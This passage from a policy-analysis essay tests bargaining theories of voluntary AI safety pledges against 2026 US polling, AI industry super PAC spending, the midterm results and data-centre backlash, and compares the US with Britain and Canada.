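| Situation | Chance of a law | Political value of signing | Total value of signing | Value of holding out | Result |
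|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An election is near and the legislature is stuck | 0.3 | 4 | 12.1 | 5.4 | Quick pledge |
| An election has just favoured regulation | 0.6 | 0 | 8.1 | 10.8 | Government seeks a law |
| An election is near and voters dislike the industry | 0.3 | −4 | 4.1 | 5.4 | No deal |

The company can respond to the second situation by offering more. When the chance of a law is 0.6, the company would accept a pledge of up to about R = 4.6. At the same level of trust, the largest such pledge is worth only about 10.3 to the government, still less than holding out. If outside audits raised the government's trust to 70%, the same pledge would be worth about 12 and the government would sign. An election that favours regulation can therefore lead to a better agreement instead of a law, provided someone can check whether the company complies.

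Electoral exposure could explain any of the three results, so it explains very little without separate evidence of how voters see the industry and how likely a law is to pass.

### What Americans told pollsters

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% of American adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society. The online poll surveyed 1,277 adults over four days ending on 20 September 2026 and had a margin of error of 3 percentage points.

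Most respondents (73%) said that developing AI safely was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% preferred staying ahead. That question named a trade-off, whereas it is easy to agree that companies should do more when the question mentions none. On slowing AI development, 55% said it would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, so about a third had no clear opinion.

The next Reuters/Ipsos poll began the day after Trump signed the accord and ran for six days, ending on 5 October. Of 3,526 registered voters, 57%, including a third of Republicans, said his administration had not taken AI risks seriously enough or at all, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. If the signing earned the president any credit, it wasn't enough to persuade most voters. Finding out whether it helped a little would require answers to the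 same question from before the signing.

In that poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI. About 62% of voters thought AI could get out of control and threaten humanity's future, roughly the same share as in August 2025. The incidents and warnings in between therefore don't seem to have made many more people afraid of AI, although they may have led those who already were to think about it more.

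Voters still ranked AI well below other issues. An AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October asked which issues were among the most important to their vote, and EconoTimes gives these results:

| Issue | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| Economy | 85% |
| Cost of living | 84% |
| Health care | 69% |
| War in Iran | 64% |
| Artificial intelligence | 35% |

Gallup found much the same order in October, with the economy, health care and the Iran war at the top (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Among registered voters, 30% said data centre construction was extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% for Iran.

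Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. The poll can't show how many considered AI the country's top issue, because AI was not among the six choices it offered. The economy came first at 39% and the state of democracy second at 33%, according to Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026).

The AP Voter Poll, a survey of about 80,000 voters, asked what was "crucial" to their vote. About half named government corruption, about half named the cost of living, and fewer named AI data centres, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). NBC and CBS helped sponsor the survey, so similar results from those networks may not be independent confirmation.

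Neither party has persuaded voters that it handles AI better. In an NBC poll of 1,000 registered voters in March, 20% preferred the Republicans on the issue and 19% the Democrats, while 33% said neither was doing a good job, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). Voters were still split in November. Both parties can therefore hope to win votes on AI, but they cannot be sure that a deal with the companies would help.

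### Two rival campaign funds

The AI industry's campaign money went mainly through two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter rules for AI | Light federal rules that override state laws |
| Prominent backers | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
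| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 (59%) | 41 of 48 (85%) |

The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's count from the week of the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) notes that a separate tracker put all AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races at only $79 million. The groups' own totals may include state races and other costs.

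Anthropic's role is less direct than the table suggests. The company gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that the money not go to elections, according to HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter summarising an investigation by The Intercept. Amodei personally gave $1 million. Even so, an official negotiating with Anthropic or OpenAI may know that people at the company are helping to fund the official's campaign or an opponent's.

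The win rates provide almost no evidence of whether the money worked, because a group can have a high win rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, some with little record on AI. As an invented example, suppose 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning without its help, and the other eight each had a 50% chance. About 42 would have won if the group had spent nothing, one more than actually did.

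Donating to a candidate who will win anyway can still make sense if the donor wants access. A bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so blocking a law takes far fewer allies than passing one. In the bargaining models, the ease of blocking makes a law less likely and means a company will accept only weaker terms.

But campaign spending does not guarantee that a candidate will support the funders' positions. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, and Donalds then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

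### The defeat of Alex Bores

Leading the Future's best-known success was in a Democratic primary for the House of Representatives in Manhattan in June. The group spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, though HR NEWS reports $13.2 million. With 85% of the vote counted, Micah Lasher had 39.1% and Bores had 35%.

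The result is hard to read as a vote against AI regulation because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan notes. Lasher had endorsements from Governor Kathy Hochul and the retiring congressman, and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent another $10 million on the race. Bores argued that the attacks drew attention to AI, and many observers thought they helped him more than they hurt him, but nobody can know how the race would have gone without them.

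The victory cost Leading the Future donations. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after heavy pushback from OpenAI employees. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that there would be no more money. Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Both networks then largely avoided close contests. Five days before the election, The Intercept published an analysis of campaign filings showing that the networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Culpepper's theory would predict this once voters are paying attention, though the networks may also have seen little point in fighting a strong swing towards the Democrats.

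Leading the Future made an exception for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina whose Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". NDTV Profit puts the network's spending on Graham at more than $4.1 million. Stan and *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) both report $4.8 million from two linked super PACs. The totals may have different cut-off dates or cover different groups. Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier.

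### Did voters punish ties to AI companies?

Miller and colleagues present the Democrats' victory as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas after campaigning against data centres. Colorado voters elected Manny Rutinel, who had made support for state AI laws central to the campaign. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by Stan's count.

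People who wanted this outcome made many of the boldest claims about it. Bores said that siding with the worst parts of the industry was "just kryptonite for a campaign", and the leaders of two super PACs that favour regulation said much the same. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, is more persuasive because she had less reason to welcome the outcome. She told Miller and colleagues that AI and data centres were certainly a factor in turning voters off the Republican message.

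The ballot measures are the best evidence that voters were angry about something connected with AI, because people were voting directly on data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concludes that this anger helped the Democrats. But someone who votes against a data centre because of noise and higher electricity bills may not have an opinion on testing frontier models. The two attitudes do overlap. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good also opposed having a data centre nearby.

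The other explanation is that voters were angry about prices and the president, and would have voted Republicans out regardless of their views on AI. Consumer prices had risen 3.7% in a year, and petrol cost $1.27 a gallon more than a year earlier, according to Outlook India's *Trump Agenda Trails Cost Of Living And Iran War In Voters’ Priorities*. In the NBC exit poll, 63% disapproved of Trump's performance and 44% said that opposing him was one reason for their vote. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes the winning coalition as united against Trump but divided over which issues matter most.

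Three pieces of evidence favour this second explanation:

- Most Republicans supported by either AI network lost in the closest races, according to a count by Fortune that Stan cites. If voters had mainly been punishing ties to the industry's anti-regulation side, Public First's Republicans should have done noticeably better.
- Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, said in September that "we must slow down development" of AI. He lost anyway.
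- Most Republican voters opposed having a data centre in their area, CBS News found, but still voted mainly for Republicans.

A national swing is therefore the better explanation for the overall result. Over half of voters told CBS News that data centres were a major factor, so data centres probably added to the swing in some places. There is little evidence that a candidate's position on frontier AI safety decided any race for Congress.

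One election can't show how voters and campaign money affect willingness to negotiate. Candidates who opposed data centres were often Democrats in a year when Democrats were winning, so the effects of party and policy are hard to separate. The AI networks chose whom to support, so their candidates differed from others before they received any money. Pollsters asked about regulation in general, not whether people preferred a law or an agreement with the companies. The result also doesn't show how voters would judge a government after a serious AI accident, the case that matters most for Weaver's theory.

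A survey experiment could separate some of these effects by showing people candidates who differ only in their positions on AI and their donors. Comparing the same districts in 2028 would also help, particularly if the economy is better by then.

Politicians may not wait for that evidence, and their beliefs about an election affect policy even when they are wrong. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser at a progressive advocacy group, predicted that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of opposing voters on AI than of the industry's money. Representative Greg Casar called the results an early sign of a political earthquake over AI and said the new House majority must make the issue a top priority. If AI companies think enough members share that view, they have reason to offer better terms before a bill gets far.

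### What changed before and after the vote

Politicians changed their positions on data centres well before the midterm elections. By August, candidates in both parties were distancing themselves from projects that their leaders had courted for years, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, had generally supported data centres but restricted them after his Republican opponent said he was too favourable to technology companies. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, endorsed an "audit" of data centre development.

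Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026), which describes both governors' moves, also cites a Washington Post study of candidates' online posts. In those posts, comments about data centres went from mostly positive in 2024 to clearly negative in 2026 in both parties. This is fairly strong evidence that electoral risk is influencing politicians, because the shift occurred in both parties and, in Shapiro's case, followed a specific attack.

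The evidence on frontier safety is much weaker. In mid-September House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium and said he would recall the House to vote "if we had the solution", as Basu reported. He first wanted a meeting between Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the main AI companies. The White House held a similar meeting about two weeks later, which produced the accord. Leaders who faced an election within weeks and could not agree on a bill chose a quick pledge, as the first row of the table of predictions suggests. But Trump and Johnson also disliked regulation, so they might have made the same choice without an election.

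A month after the election, the Associated Press reported that several AI bills and drafts were circulating in Congress, some with support from both parties, and that some Republicans had joined proposals to slow AI development. Lawmakers had not decided whether to create a new Senate committee on AI. The Republican majority that lost the election remained in charge until January, so it is not yet possible to tell from votes in the new Congress whether members have changed their behaviour.

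Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Rutinel are new House members who both won with help from Public First. Their knowledge of the subject will make it easier for Democrats to draft a detailed bill, and they have experience bargaining over one with the industry.

In December, the six companies accepted dates for carrying out the accord. This is consistent with the view that a greater threat of legislation leads to better voluntary terms, but the companies could equally have been responding to the incidents with AI agents.

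### A president who cannot run again

The Constitution bars Trump from a third term, so he has less to fear from voters than members of Congress who want to be re-elected. If the risk of losing an election affects politicians' positions on AI, his position should have changed less than theirs.

Trump defended the industry when opposition to data centres grew in the summer of 2026, while Abbott and many other Republicans were retreating, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026). He had reacted similarly after the state elections of November 2025. Critics of data centres had the upper hand in those elections, Fortune (2025) reported, although no exit poll showed that the issue had decided people's votes. About five weeks later, Trump signed his order against state AI laws, which Fortune called another win for the industry.

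Trump also doesn't seem to have taken the midterms as a judgement on his policies. Adevărul reports that he said the vote was not a verdict on him and that Republicans would have won easily if he had been on the ballot. If he believes that, he has little reason to change course. In December, the Associated Press described him as still resisting anything that might hinder the AI industry.

This comparison supports the theory only moderately. Trump believes AI is essential to competition with China and to the stock market, and he might have kept the same policy even if he could run again. He also still had a stake in elections despite his term limit, since he wanted his party to keep Congress. About six in ten Democratic voters wanted the next Congress to make investigating his administration one of its highest priorities, according to Outlook India. His decision to sign an accord five weeks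 before the midterms suggests he cared somewhat about how his party looked on AI.

Senators offer a cleaner test because they serve six-year terms and only about a third face voters at each election. If the nearness of an election matters, Republicans up for re-election in 2028 should be more willing to support AI rules in 2027 than Republicans with similar views who won in 2026 and don't face voters again until 2032.

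### Britain

Britain's experience suggests that campaign money and a divided legislature are not the main obstacles to an AI law. British law limits what parties and outside groups can spend on a general election, whereas American super PACs can spend without limit. Labour also has a large majority, yet its promised AI bill has not appeared.

Governments can evidently put off legislating without pressure from super PACs, as Britain has. One suspected reason for the British delay is fear of harming economic growth, which is consistent with Lindblom's argument about investment. That argument may apply more strongly in Britain because most frontier developers are American and could more easily put their next project elsewhere.

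The timing also goes against the prediction that laws follow elections. AI was a minor issue in the 2024 campaign, so ministers could leave Labour's promise unfulfilled without many voters noticing. This fits Culpepper's theory better than it fits any theory about donors.

Canada's government, which also answers to a parliament, moved much faster than Britain's once the public was angry. It introduced its chatbot bill four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, without the pressure of a federal election. The comparison suggests that public attention can matter more than the electoral calendar, but Canadian ministers were reacting to eight deaths that people connected with a particular company. A government trying to prevent a first disaster has to ask voters to accept the burdens of a rule before they have seen the harm it is meant to stop.
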